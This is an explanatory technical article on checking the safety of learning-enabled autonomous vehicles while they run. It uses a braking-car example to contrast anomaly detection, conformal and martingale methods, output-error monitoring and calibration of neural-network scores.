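# Runtime safety assessment for learning-enabled autonomous systems beyond anomaly detection

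## What is a learning-enabled autonomous system, and what does checking its safety at runtime involve?

An autonomous system is a machine that acts in the physical world with little or no human supervision, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone, an aircraft that lands itself, or a hospital robot that carries supplies. Many of these machines now contain software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing as rules. A trained part, usually a neural network, is called a learning-enabled component. A machine whose controlling software includes at least one such component is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system. "Cyber-physical" means that the software and the machinery continually affect each other. Checking the system's safety at runtime means judging, while it is operating, whether it is safe now and whether it will still be safe a few seconds from now.

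### The control loop

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system's work into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors such as cameras and radar record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into objects that the rest of the system can use, such as a pedestrian eight metres ahead. Planning software predicts what may happen next and chooses a course of action, which low-level controllers carry out through the steering, motor and brakes. As the machine moves, the sensors record the changed scene and the process repeats.

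Learned components are mostly in the two middle stages. They are most common in perception, where some tasks can't be done without them. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of detecting pedestrians in colour images, which requires a deep neural network. Planning and control can be learned too, and in an "end-to-end" design a single network turns camera images into steering commands. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe the newest systems, such as cars and drones that use large language models and related models for images and actions to help with perception, reasoning and planning.

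The loop matters for safety because it passes errors from one component to the next. A perception network may output a single number without its uncertainty, and the planner then treats that number as exact. Zheng and colleagues point out that information about uncertainty can be lost at every such handover, so a high benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. But a distance error that would be disastrous close to an obstacle may have no effect far from it, because the loop has time to correct itself.

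### The example of the car

One example recurs below. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a vehicle that has stopped in its lane. A neural network uses each image from a forward-facing camera to estimate the gap between the two vehicles. The car's main controller uses that estimate and the car's speed to determine when and how hard to brake. A radar system, separate from the camera and its network, can also apply the brakes.

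Researchers have used similar set-ups for years. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) built one in a driving simulator. A camera network estimated the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a second learned component used that distance and the car's speed to bring the car to a comfortable stop. They then increased the simulated rain, whose visual effects can make the distance estimate wrong enough to cause a collision. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses darkness instead of rain. A network trained on daylight images may get the braking distance wrong at night, even though that distance should not depend on the light.

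In both cases, the camera works and the network computes exactly what its training shaped it to compute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns malfunctions, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise without any fault in the system. These hazards can come from a missed detection, fog, low sun or foreseeable human mistakes, and a self-test that looks for failed hardware does not help against them.

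### Why testing beforehand leaves gaps

Manufacturers test these systems, and regulators require them to. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which require evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Such tests find many failures, but they cannot cover every condition, and lack of effort is only part of the reason.

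A learned component has no complete specification to test against. An engineer can compare a hand-written braking routine with the equations of motion, but nobody can write down what "a stopped vehicle" looks like in every possible image, which is a large part of why engineers turned to learning. The space of inputs is also enormous. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^24,082 forms. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record, but no one can list the ones that a road will produce, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that validating the full range of operating conditions is impossible. The data that developers collect is also biased. Cai and Koutsoukos warn that it may under-represent safety-critical cases, and Hodge and colleagues note that some of those cases are too dangerous or too expensive to collect. Developers especially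 need images of near-collisions with children, for example, but staging them would be too dangerous.

Test-set results apply on the road only if the system receives the same kind of data there, which Hodge and colleagues call the "closed-world assumption". In their examples, the assumption fails after testing because a camera starts to blur, its mounting wears and vibrates, rain is heavier than anyone planned for, or someone imports a car designed for American roads into Britain. The error rate that developers measured then no longer applies to the car. A closed loop adds another difficulty because the system's actions affect its next inputs. Recordings of competent driving contain few views from a car that has braked too late, but the network receives those images after its first bad estimate.

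The UN rules also require continuous monitoring after deployment, but there "monitoring" means that manufacturers gather and report data on how their vehicles perform in service. This may lead to a correction weeks later. A car closing on a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s has only seconds, so its protection has to be on board.

### Hazards, properties and operating conditions

The standard safety terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is the absence of risk beyond what society tolerates, so a "safe" system still carries some risk. In the example, the harm would be injury to the passengers, and the hazard is a heavy car moving towards an obstacle.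 The network's wrong estimate is an error, distinct from both, that may or may not turn the hazard into harm.

A safety property is a statement of what must always hold, precise enough for a computer to check. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give a simple example for a pole balanced on a moving cart: for 20 time steps, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of its starting line. Turning a general aim into such a statement can be easy. Ferreira and colleagues describe an industrial robot that must not collide with a human, which its engineers can translate into a rule comparing the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects.

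The same translation is harder for a road car. A laser return does not distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, behind which it need only slow down a little, and a car that stopped for everything would be useless. Raw camera pixels can't be used to check for collisions until a network has interpreted them. The engineers therefore end up stating their property in terms of a quantity that only the component in doubt can supply, which causes much of the difficulty of runtime assessment. The separate radar in the example matters partly because it provides another measurement of the gap.

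The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to operate. The European Commission's regulation mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. The car's ODD might be dry urban roads in daylight, at speeds up to 60 km/h. Outside the ODD, there are no longer grounds for expecting good performance, but an accident is not necessarily near. The boundary can also be hard to check. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that limits on weather or speed do not always correspond to limits on the appearance of the images the network has to process.

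### Monitors and their mistakes

A runtime monitor is a component that observes the system during operation and raises an alarm or gives a score. It may check a network's inputs, internal values, or outputs, or the motion of the whole vehicle. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) note that a monitor and the network it watches both make heavy demands on the vehicle's computing hardware, so giving the monitor more time can improve its accuracy but worsen the network's performance.

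Monitors go wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to raise an alarm when the thing it should detect is present. A false alarm is an alarm when that thing is absent. Two ratios summarise how often each occurs:

- recall = correct alarms ÷ all cases that called for an alarm
- precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms raised

Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips and would hit something on 20 of them. Its monitor raises an alarm on 45 trips, including 18 of those 20, so its recall is 18/20, or 90 per cent. The other 27 alarms are false, so its precision is 18/45, or 40 per cent. Most of the alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate, 27 out of 980 harmless trips, is below 3 per cent. The same will happen with almost any monitor for a rare danger, so precision is hard to judge without knowing how common the danger was in the test.

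False alarms reduce availability, the share of the time in which the system delivers its service instead of rejecting outputs or stopping. A monitor that raised an alarm on every trip would have perfect recall, but the robot would never complete a delivery. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe this tradeoff between needless rejections, which reduce availability, and misses, which let hazardous predictions through.

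The safety case addresses whether the resulting balance is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry taken from a defence standard, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. An argument that a vehicle is safe in daylight therefore doesn't show that it is safe at night. The approach has now spread beyond defence and heavy industry, and the UN's new rules for driverless vehicles are based on it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

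### Four questions for a monitor

"Is the system safe?" is too vague for a monitor to answer. Engineers have in practice built monitors for narrower questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. Four of them matter here, and the sections that follow take them in this order:

1. Is the input unusual?
2. Is the model's output wrong?
3. Will the system violate a safety property?
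4. Can harm still be avoided?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Deciding this requires only the input and some record of the training data, not information about the car's speed, the stopped vehicle ahead, or the network in use.

Whether the output is wrong depends on the particular network. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. Any input outside that set is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Replacing the network with another trained on the same images changes the set but not the distribution. When the output is a gap in metres, exact equality is too strict, so engineers would have to choose a tolerance.

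Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate how these notions differ. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training images may include so few examples that the network never learns it. The difficult case is a sign that the training data cover but the network has failed to learn because of how its developers set up the training. The output is then wrong even though the input is ordinary and the car is inside its ODD.

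To predict a violation of a safety property, a monitor must consider the whole vehicle rather than a single component. It needs the speed, the gap, the controller's likely behaviour and a forecast of the next few seconds. Underestimating the gap makes the car brake early and keep its distance, but an overestimate of the same size may be fatal. The monitor's predictions also depend on the accuracy of the system that locates the vehicle and the objects around it. Lin and colleagues assume that their monitor has error-free information about the vehicle's state and the obstacles, which isolates the prediction problem. In the example, the gap estimate itself may be wrong, so forecasting the car's motion cannot replace checking the network's output.

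ISO/IEC define risk partly by the probability of harm, which depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the car, that chance depends on how much road is left, how well the tyres grip, and whether the radar system can brake in time. A violation predicted with plenty of road left is a reason to hand over to the radar system, but the same prediction half a second before impact is nearly useless, even though it is correct.

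Whether an alarm is correct therefore depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose heavy rain makes the images unlike anything in the training set, but the network still estimates the gap accurately. An alarm is then correct if the monitor is meant to detect unusual inputs, but false if it is meant to detect wrong outputs. Precision and recall mean little unless we know which of these the monitor is meant to detect.

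## What does an anomaly detector measure, and why is that not the same as danger?

An anomaly detector scores how much each input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score is too high. Engineers often hope the alarm will warn of danger as well as unusual inputs. Whether it can depends on what the score measures, which is easiest to see by following one method from the camera image to the alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos's method for a simulated braking car is a good example because it relies on a statistical guarantee whose limits later work has made clear. The method is a form of inductive conformal anomaly detection. It is "conformal" because it checks how well a new input conforms to earlier ones, and "inductive" because the slow learning step happens once, before the car drives.

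### Scoring an image

The developers need two sets of data, a proper training set and a calibration set. They train a second neural network, which acts as the detector, on the proper training set only. For the braking car, the proper training set was the 8,160 images used to train the distance network, and the calibration set was 2,040 other images. The simulator's rain setting, which runs from 0 to 100, was between 0 and 20 in all of these images.

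The detector is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a much shorter code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the autoencoder must rely on regularities in the training images, such as where the road usually lies. It rebuilds images without those regularities poorly. "Variational" means that the encoder produces a range of plausible codes instead of one, so the decoder can generate several slightly different reconstructions of the same image.

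The score, which the literature calls a nonconformity score, is the squared difference between the image x and its reconstruction x̂, added up over the pixels:

- α = ‖x − x̂‖²

The formula contains nothing about the distance network or the car's motion.

### From a score to a p-value

A score of, say, 412 means little on its own. The calibration images provide a scale, since they are ordinary images that the autoencoder did not train on. (It reproduces its own training images better than fresh ones, so a comparison with those would make every new image look odd.) The detector counts how many of the n calibration scores are at least as large as the new one and turns the count into a p-value. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the standard formula, here written for scores where larger means stranger:

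- p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose two of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score. Then p = (1 + 2) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03. Cai and Koutsoukos don't add 1 to the numerator or denominator, which would give 2 ÷ 99, or about 0.02. The difference hardly matters with 2,040 calibration images, but adding 1 to both makes the guarantee exact.

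That guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. If the 99 calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, then, ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the top three is therefore 3 in 100. The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or how well the autoencoder works. An engineer who sets the alarm at p ≤ 0.05 can expect it to go off for 5 per cent of ordinary images.

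A 5 per cent false-alarm rate is high for a vehicle, because a camera that delivers ten frames a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds. The number of calibration scores limits how strict the threshold can be. With 99 scores, p can never be lower than 0.01, so even the strictest usable threshold gives a false alarm every ten seconds. To reduce that to one an hour, the engineer would need about 36,000 calibration images and would have to raise an alarm only when a new image scores higher than all of them.

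The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected. Bates and colleagues point out that this average gives little assurance to someone who has only one set. With 99 independent calibration images, a particular detector's true false-alarm rate varies around 5 per cent with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so one developer may get 3 per cent and another 8. With 2,040 images, the standard deviation falls to about half a percentage point.

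### Adding up the evidence

To avoid all these alarms, the detector has to combine many p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos do this with a test martingale, which *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) explains as a gambler's capital. The gambler starts with one unit and bets before each observation that its p-value will be small. If the data are exchangeable, the game is fair as *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) defines it, meaning that the expected capital after the next bet equals the current capital. Large gains are therefore evidence that the data are not exchangeable.

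One such bet multiplies the capital by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.03 multiplies the capital by 2.9, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, which makes the bet fair. Starting from a capital of 1, one frame with p = 0.03 followed by three unremarkable frames with p = 0.5 brings the capital back to about 1, while five frames in a row with p = 0.03 bring it to about 200. Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all values of ε, so they don't have to choose one.

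By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c if the data are exchangeable. An alarm set to go off when the capital reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs, which is much better than one false alarm every two seconds.

Vovk and colleagues note that the gambler's capital shrinks while nothing unusual happens, and that recovering the loss may take a long time. With ε = 0.5, ten seconds of ordinary driving at ten frames a second will typically reduce the capital to a few billionths of a unit. It then takes about 23 frames with p = 0.03 to reach 100, where five would have been enough at the start. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) procedure, which in effect lets the gambler start afresh but gives a weaker guarantee. In Vovk and colleagues' version, the expected wait for a false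 alarm is at least c observations, where c is the alarm threshold. For c = 100 that is ten seconds of driving, so a useful detector would need a much higher threshold.

### What happens to the guarantee on the road

Each of these results assumes exchangeable data, and images from a moving car are not exchangeable. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. If one gets a low p-value because of an odd-looking lorry, so will the next, and the gambler will win several times on one piece of evidence. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, also observe that developers train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips in all sorts of weather, whereas a vehicle on one trip will probably meet only one kind. Even a normal trip then differs from the shuffled training set.

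Such correlation can greatly increase false alarms, as a recent experiment in forecasting shows. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied martingale monitors for models that forecast 96 steps ahead. Consecutive forecasts are scored against windows that share 95 of their 96 values, so their errors are correlated. They simulated 60 runs in which nothing had changed, with an alarm threshold that should produce at most about three false alarms. Two or three runs raised an alarm when each forecast had fresh data, but 58 or 59 did when the data overlapped. Using only every 96th forecast restored the false-alarm guarantee, but a braking car can't wait for frames that are far enough apart to be independent.

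Cai and Koutsoukos tried to get round the problem by taking all their p-values from a single moment. For each camera image, their autoencoder generates several reconstructions, typically ten, and the detector computes a p-value for each and feeds them to the martingale. A CUSUM step then adds up the results over time:

- S(now) = max(0, S(previous) + log M − δ)

Here M is the martingale value for an image, δ is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero in ordinary conditions, and the alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold. In 2020 they argued that the ten p-values were independent and evenly spread, as the theory requires. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) corrected this in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*. The reconstructions all come from the same image, so if that image is slightly odd, all ten p-values will be low. The statistic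 is still sensible in that it grows when images look strange, but the developers choose its thresholds by trial.

The detector nevertheless did well in tests. Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches to a stopped car, and in 92 of them the rain rose above the training range. The detector caught all 92 and raised between zero and two false alarms in the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. On average, it raised the alarm between about 0.9 and 1 second after the rain left the training range. A car travelling at 90 km/h covers 25 metres in a second. These figures come from one detector in one kind of simulated rain, and Cai and Koutsoukos had searched for settings that would keep the average delay below 25 frames. Even zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3 per cent per run. They also stopped each run at the first alarm, so we cannot tell how many of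 the 92 would have ended in a collision.

### Misses

Even if all the assumptions held, the guarantee would limit how often the detector raises an alarm on ordinary inputs, but not how often it misses unusual ones. Vovk and colleagues call limiting false alarms validity and limiting misses efficiency. Validity is automatic in their framework, whereas achieving efficiency "is often an art".

A detector that ignored the camera and gave every image a random score would still produce valid p-values, because its scores would be exchangeable. An alarm set at p ≤ 0.05 would go off for exactly the promised 5 per cent of ordinary images. It would also go off for only 5 per cent of images of dense fog, a lens covered in mud, or anything else, so it would miss the other 95 per cent. Its false-alarm rate would not reveal this. A real autoencoder is far better, but only experiments can establish how much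 better, and only for the kinds of anomaly that somebody thought to test. If an autoencoder happened to reproduce fog well, because fog has little detail to get wrong, foggy images would receive low scores, and the theory does not rule this out.

Some changes cannot be detected by any detector that works from inputs alone. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, classify shifts in the data by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for a given input does not. For example, rain changes the picture but not the distance to a car 30 metres away. In a label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, for example because the car meets more obstacles at close range than its training data contained. In a concept shift, the inputs keep their old distribution but the right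 answer for a given input changes. In a label concept shift, the answers keep their distribution but the inputs that go with each answer change.

Their example of the last comes from emergency braking, where a network may misjudge the distance to a vehicle of a type or size that was not in its training data. A camera network probably relies partly on how large a vehicle appears, so a new model that is smaller than usual but otherwise familiar could look just like an ordinary car further away. The image would look normal, but the network would overestimate the distance. Cai and colleagues improve on the earlier detector by making the autoencoder use the network's output as well as its input, which helps when the two do not match. Here they would match, because the output is what the training data implied for such an image. To catch the error, the car needs a more direct measurement of the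 distance, such as one from radar.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

The gap between an unusual input and a wrong output is easiest to state by defining the perfect monitor for each. Guérin and colleagues do this as follows, with 1 standing for an alarm and 0 for silence:

- perfect OOD monitor: m(x) = 0 if x belongs to the training distribution, and 1 otherwise
- perfect OMS monitor for the network f: m(x) = 0 if f(x) = Ω(x), and 1 otherwise

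As before, Ω(x) is the true answer. The two monitors give different results for unusual inputs that the network handles correctly and for ordinary inputs that it gets wrong.

The OMS definition is exact wherever the true answer is known, but the OOD definition is inexact because nobody has specified where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of animals and vehicles that they made progressively brighter. Their network was right about 93.7 per cent of the originals, 80.4 per cent at brightness factor 2, 55.2 per cent at factor 3 and 37.9 per cent at factor 4. Someone has to decide how bright a picture must be before it no longer belongs to the training distribution, and the detector's measured performance will depend on that choice.

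Guérin and colleagues then measured how much the difference matters. They combined each of three standard collections of small images, two of everyday objects and one of house numbers, with nine sets of unusual images. Three of the nine sets contained objects the network had no category for, three contained ordinary test images that had been brightened, blurred or made blocky, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks, small changes designed to make the network fail. They tested two network designs on each of the 27 combinations, for a total of 54 test cases.

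The researchers knew which images came from which set, so they could simulate a perfect OOD monitor instead of testing a real one, and count how many of the network's errors it would catch. For new kinds of object, where every answer the network gives is wrong, the median recall of errors was still below 0.93. It was lower for the altered images and the attacks. The simulated monitor missed the network's errors on ordinary images, which a perfect OOD monitor by definition never flags.

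In an example based on the brightness figures, the network processes 1,000 original images, including 63 that it gets wrong, and 1,000 unusual ones. A perfect OOD monitor flags all the unusual images and none of the originals.

| The 1,000 unusual images | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught (recall) | Share of alarms that catch an error (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness factor 2 | 196 | 196 of 259, or 76% | 20% |
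| Brightness factor 3 | 448 | 448 of 511, or 88% | 45% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 621 | 621 of 684, or 91% | 62% |
| New kinds of object | 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,063, or 94% | 100% |

The monitor does worst where the change is mildest, and mild changes are presumably what a vehicle meets most often. The table also favours the monitor by assuming that half of all images are unusual. If only 100 images in 10,000 showed a new kind of object, the network would make about 624 errors on the ordinary images, and the perfect monitor would catch only the 100 errors on the new objects, or 14 per cent of the 724 total. That share would be higher for a network that made fewer errors on ordinary images. So the figure of 0.93 should not be applied to a car, although the reason behind it applies to any network that makes mistakes on familiar inputs.

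Even among real detectors, as opposed to a hypothetical perfect OOD monitor, the best at spotting unusual images may not be the best at spotting errors. Guérin and colleagues ranked six published monitors by how well each detected unusual images and again by how well each detected errors, and the rankings differed. Two of the monitors compare a network's internal values with those that the training images produced, and the other four use its output scores. The monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at spotting unusual images, so a developer who chose by the usual OOD benchmarks could have passed over it.

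Developers can narrow the gap between anomaly and danger by making the score account for how much each part of the image affects the network's output. In one simulated run, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reproduced badly. The p-values dropped, although the sign had no bearing on the distance to the car ahead. In their 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos therefore used a saliency map to weight each pixel's error by that pixel's influence on the distance network's output, which weakened the sign's effect. This weighting removes some irrelevant alarms, but a strange patch in an influential part of the image may still not harm the estimate. Cai and Koutsoukos had conceded in 2020 that out-of-distribution inputs do not necessarily lead to large errors.

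### Wrong outputs and danger

Even a perfect OMS monitor would not measure danger, because it treats all errors alike. Sinha and colleagues compare a delivery drone that fails to detect an unfamiliar species of bird far away with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. Both errors involve an unusual object, but the second is much more likely to end in a crash. They conclude that measuring uncertainty about a model's inputs is a necessary first step but not enough, and that a monitor must also track how the uncertainty affects later decisions. They add that a system may tolerate an occasional missed detection but not a long run of them, so a monitor must also work out how many in a row the vehicle can tolerate.

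Suppose the car approaching a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s can brake at 6 m/s², and its controller brakes fully once the estimated gap falls to 30 metres. Ignoring delays, the car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 6), or about 19 metres, to stop. If the network overestimates the gap by 5 metres, braking starts 25 metres away and the car stops with about 6 metres to spare. If it overestimates the gap by 15 metres, braking starts 15 metres away and the car hits the vehicle at nearly 7 m/s, about 24 km/h. The second error is three times as large as the first, but only the second causes a collision. The same 15-metre error would have had no effect on braking if it had occurred at 80 metres and disappeared by 50.

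Danger can also arise when there is no error for a monitor to detect. On a road with invisible ice, the image may be ordinary and the estimated gap may be exact, but the car will not stop within 19 metres.

Experiments show that anomalies do not always lead to danger. Besides the braking car, Cai and Koutsoukos tested their detector on a simulated car that a single network steered from camera images, on roads where an attacker had painted black lines to mislead it. The detector flagged all 105 attacks, but only 69 of them led to a crash, so its precision as a crash detector was 66 per cent. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether a detector could tell the harmful attacks from the rest using the images alone.

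Lin and colleagues designed an experiment to separate anomaly from danger, using the pole balanced on a cart. They trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. They then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, ran 100 simulations for each setting, and recorded how safe and how unusual each run was.

Their measure of safety is the margin by which the system keeps within its limits:

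- ρ = the smallest value, over 20 time steps, of 12 − |pole angle| and 2.4 − |cart position|

If ρ is positive, the pole and the cart stayed within bounds throughout. The two terms are in different units, so the size of ρ is only a rough guide, but its sign is exact. The measure of strangeness is an estimate of how likely each 20-step trajectory would have been in the original training environment.

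The likelihood was high only at the original settings. At many other settings it dropped sharply while the margin stayed high. The network was receiving sequences of positions and speeds unlike any from its training, but on average it still kept the pole up. An alarm based on likelihood would have gone off at most of the altered settings, including many where nothing was going wrong.

The experiment can't show how often unusual inputs are harmless for a car, because a cart with a pole is a toy problem and the network received exact measurements instead of camera images. The controller coped with different pole masses but did worse as gravity increased and for a certain range of pole lengths. Unlike the likelihood, the margin distinguished these dangerous settings from the other unusual ones. Lin and colleagues went on to build a monitor that predicts the margin directly.

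### What an alarm is good for

Anomaly detection can still be useful. Hodge and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that a safety claim holds only under the conditions assumed during design, and a detector can check whether those conditions still apply. On this view, an unusual but harmless input justifies an alarm, though perhaps not an emergency stop.

Hodge and colleagues also stress that drawing a boundary around ordinary data is practical because developers often cannot list in advance the ways an input might be unusual, let alone collect examples of each. The method needs no labelled failures, but it does need clean data, since strange images left in the training set will widen the boundary. Guérin and colleagues found a related effect when they fitted Outside-the-Box. Leaving out the training images that the network got wrong raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77,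 with almost no loss of precision.

Anomaly detectors can also be quick. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines. A detector that measured only the distance from each new wine to the nearest one in the training set raised its alarm after a median of about 29 red wines. Detectors that compared the model's predictions with the true quality ratings took between about 50 and more than 700. The advantage of these slower detectors is that they react to a change only if it affects the predictions, so they raise no alarm when the model handles the new inputs well and does not need retraining. But they need the true answers, and a car on the road does not receive the true distance to the vehicle ahead a moment after estimating it.

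In the braking car, the distance network was wrong by 0.56 metres on average on test images with little or no rain. Cai and Koutsoukos used that figure to decide that the car should stop at least one metre from the obstacle. If the alarm goes off in heavier rain, an engineer can conclude only that there is no longer evidence that the 0.56-metre figure holds. The actual error might still be half a metre, but in one of their rainy runs it reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

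## How can a system tell whether its model's current output is reliable?

The braking car has no access to the true gap while driving, so it can only estimate how likely the current output is to be wrong, or how large the error may be. It has to base that estimate on the network's errors on data with known answers and on current conditions.

Classifiers, which are networks that choose from a fixed list of labels, seem to come with such an estimate. They compute a number for each label, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into positive scores that add up to 1:

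- score of label i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 0 into scores of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The scores add up to 1, as probabilities do, only because softmax divides by the total, which it does for any input. Developers often call the highest score the network's confidence, but if a dog runs into the road and the network has no label for dogs, one of its other labels may still get a score close to 1.

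Training doesn't make an image classifier's scores match its error rate. It usually keeps raising the right label's score on each training image even after the network labels all of them correctly, so scores can rise with no gain in accuracy on new images. Ferreira and colleagues warn that developers can't use raw scores to detect failures, because a network may give a wrong answer a high score. A network that estimates a distance often outputs only the distance, without a score.

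### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it agrees with the observed frequency of right answers. Of all outputs with a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. The usual measure of disagreement is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the outputs into bins by score, compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the differences, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

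- ECE = Σ (outputs in bin ÷ all outputs) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a network labels 100 images. On 60 images its score averages 0.95, and 48 of the labels (80 per cent) are right. On the other 40 its score averages 0.60, and 26 of the labels (65 per cent) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The choice of bins affects the result. If we put all 100 images in one bin, the average score is 0.81 and the share of right answers is 0.74, so the ECE drops to 0.07. It drops because the network is overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and these errors partly cancel in the larger bin. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, call the need for bins a major limitation of ECE and note that ECE is sensitive to small test sets. They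 also describe the Brier score, which needs no bins and is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes.

A low ECE does not make a score useful to a monitor. If the network above gave every image a score of 0.74, its ECE would be zero, but the score would not help anyone find the 26 wrong answers. The ECE also covers only the outputs that a network produces. If an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around cars and people, misses a pedestrian, it draws no box and there is no score to check.

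A low expected calibration error (ECE) can hide a large drop in the number of objects a detector finds. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them on images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. One detector, YOLO11m, was better calibrated at night than in clear daylight, with an ECE of 0.014 compared with 0.021. Yet the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55 to 36 per cent at night, and the share of buses from 57 to 17 per cent. DETR, which has a different design, was already badly calibrated in clear daylight, and its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. The night images came from a different dataset, so darkness may not be the only cause of these changes.

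### Correcting the scores

The simplest way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the highest score falls from 0.867 to 0.665. Developers choose the T that makes the scores best fit the labels of held-out data. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network gives the same answers as before. T is the same for every image, so it corrects general overconfidence or underconfidence but adds no information about the current image.

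Temperature scaling works well on data like the held-out data. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of ConvNeXt, a fairly recent image classifier, from 0.094 to 0.016. They then tested corrupted versions of the same images at five levels of severity. Temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another recent classifier, by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels.

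The likely reason is that these newer networks are underconfident on ordinary images. Corruption reduces their accuracy more than their confidence scores, which brings the two closer together. Temperature scaling corrects the underconfidence beforehand, so the same corruption leaves the network overconfident. Older networks tend to be overconfident already, and corruption makes them more so.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of networks that classify satellite images, found a milder version of the same failure. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the ECE under heavy simulated cloud, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. Fitting the temperature on cloudy images might have helped, but that requires labelled images of the new conditions, which a vehicle that drives into unexpected weather does not have. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in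 unfamiliar settings, makes the same point about recalibrating detectors.

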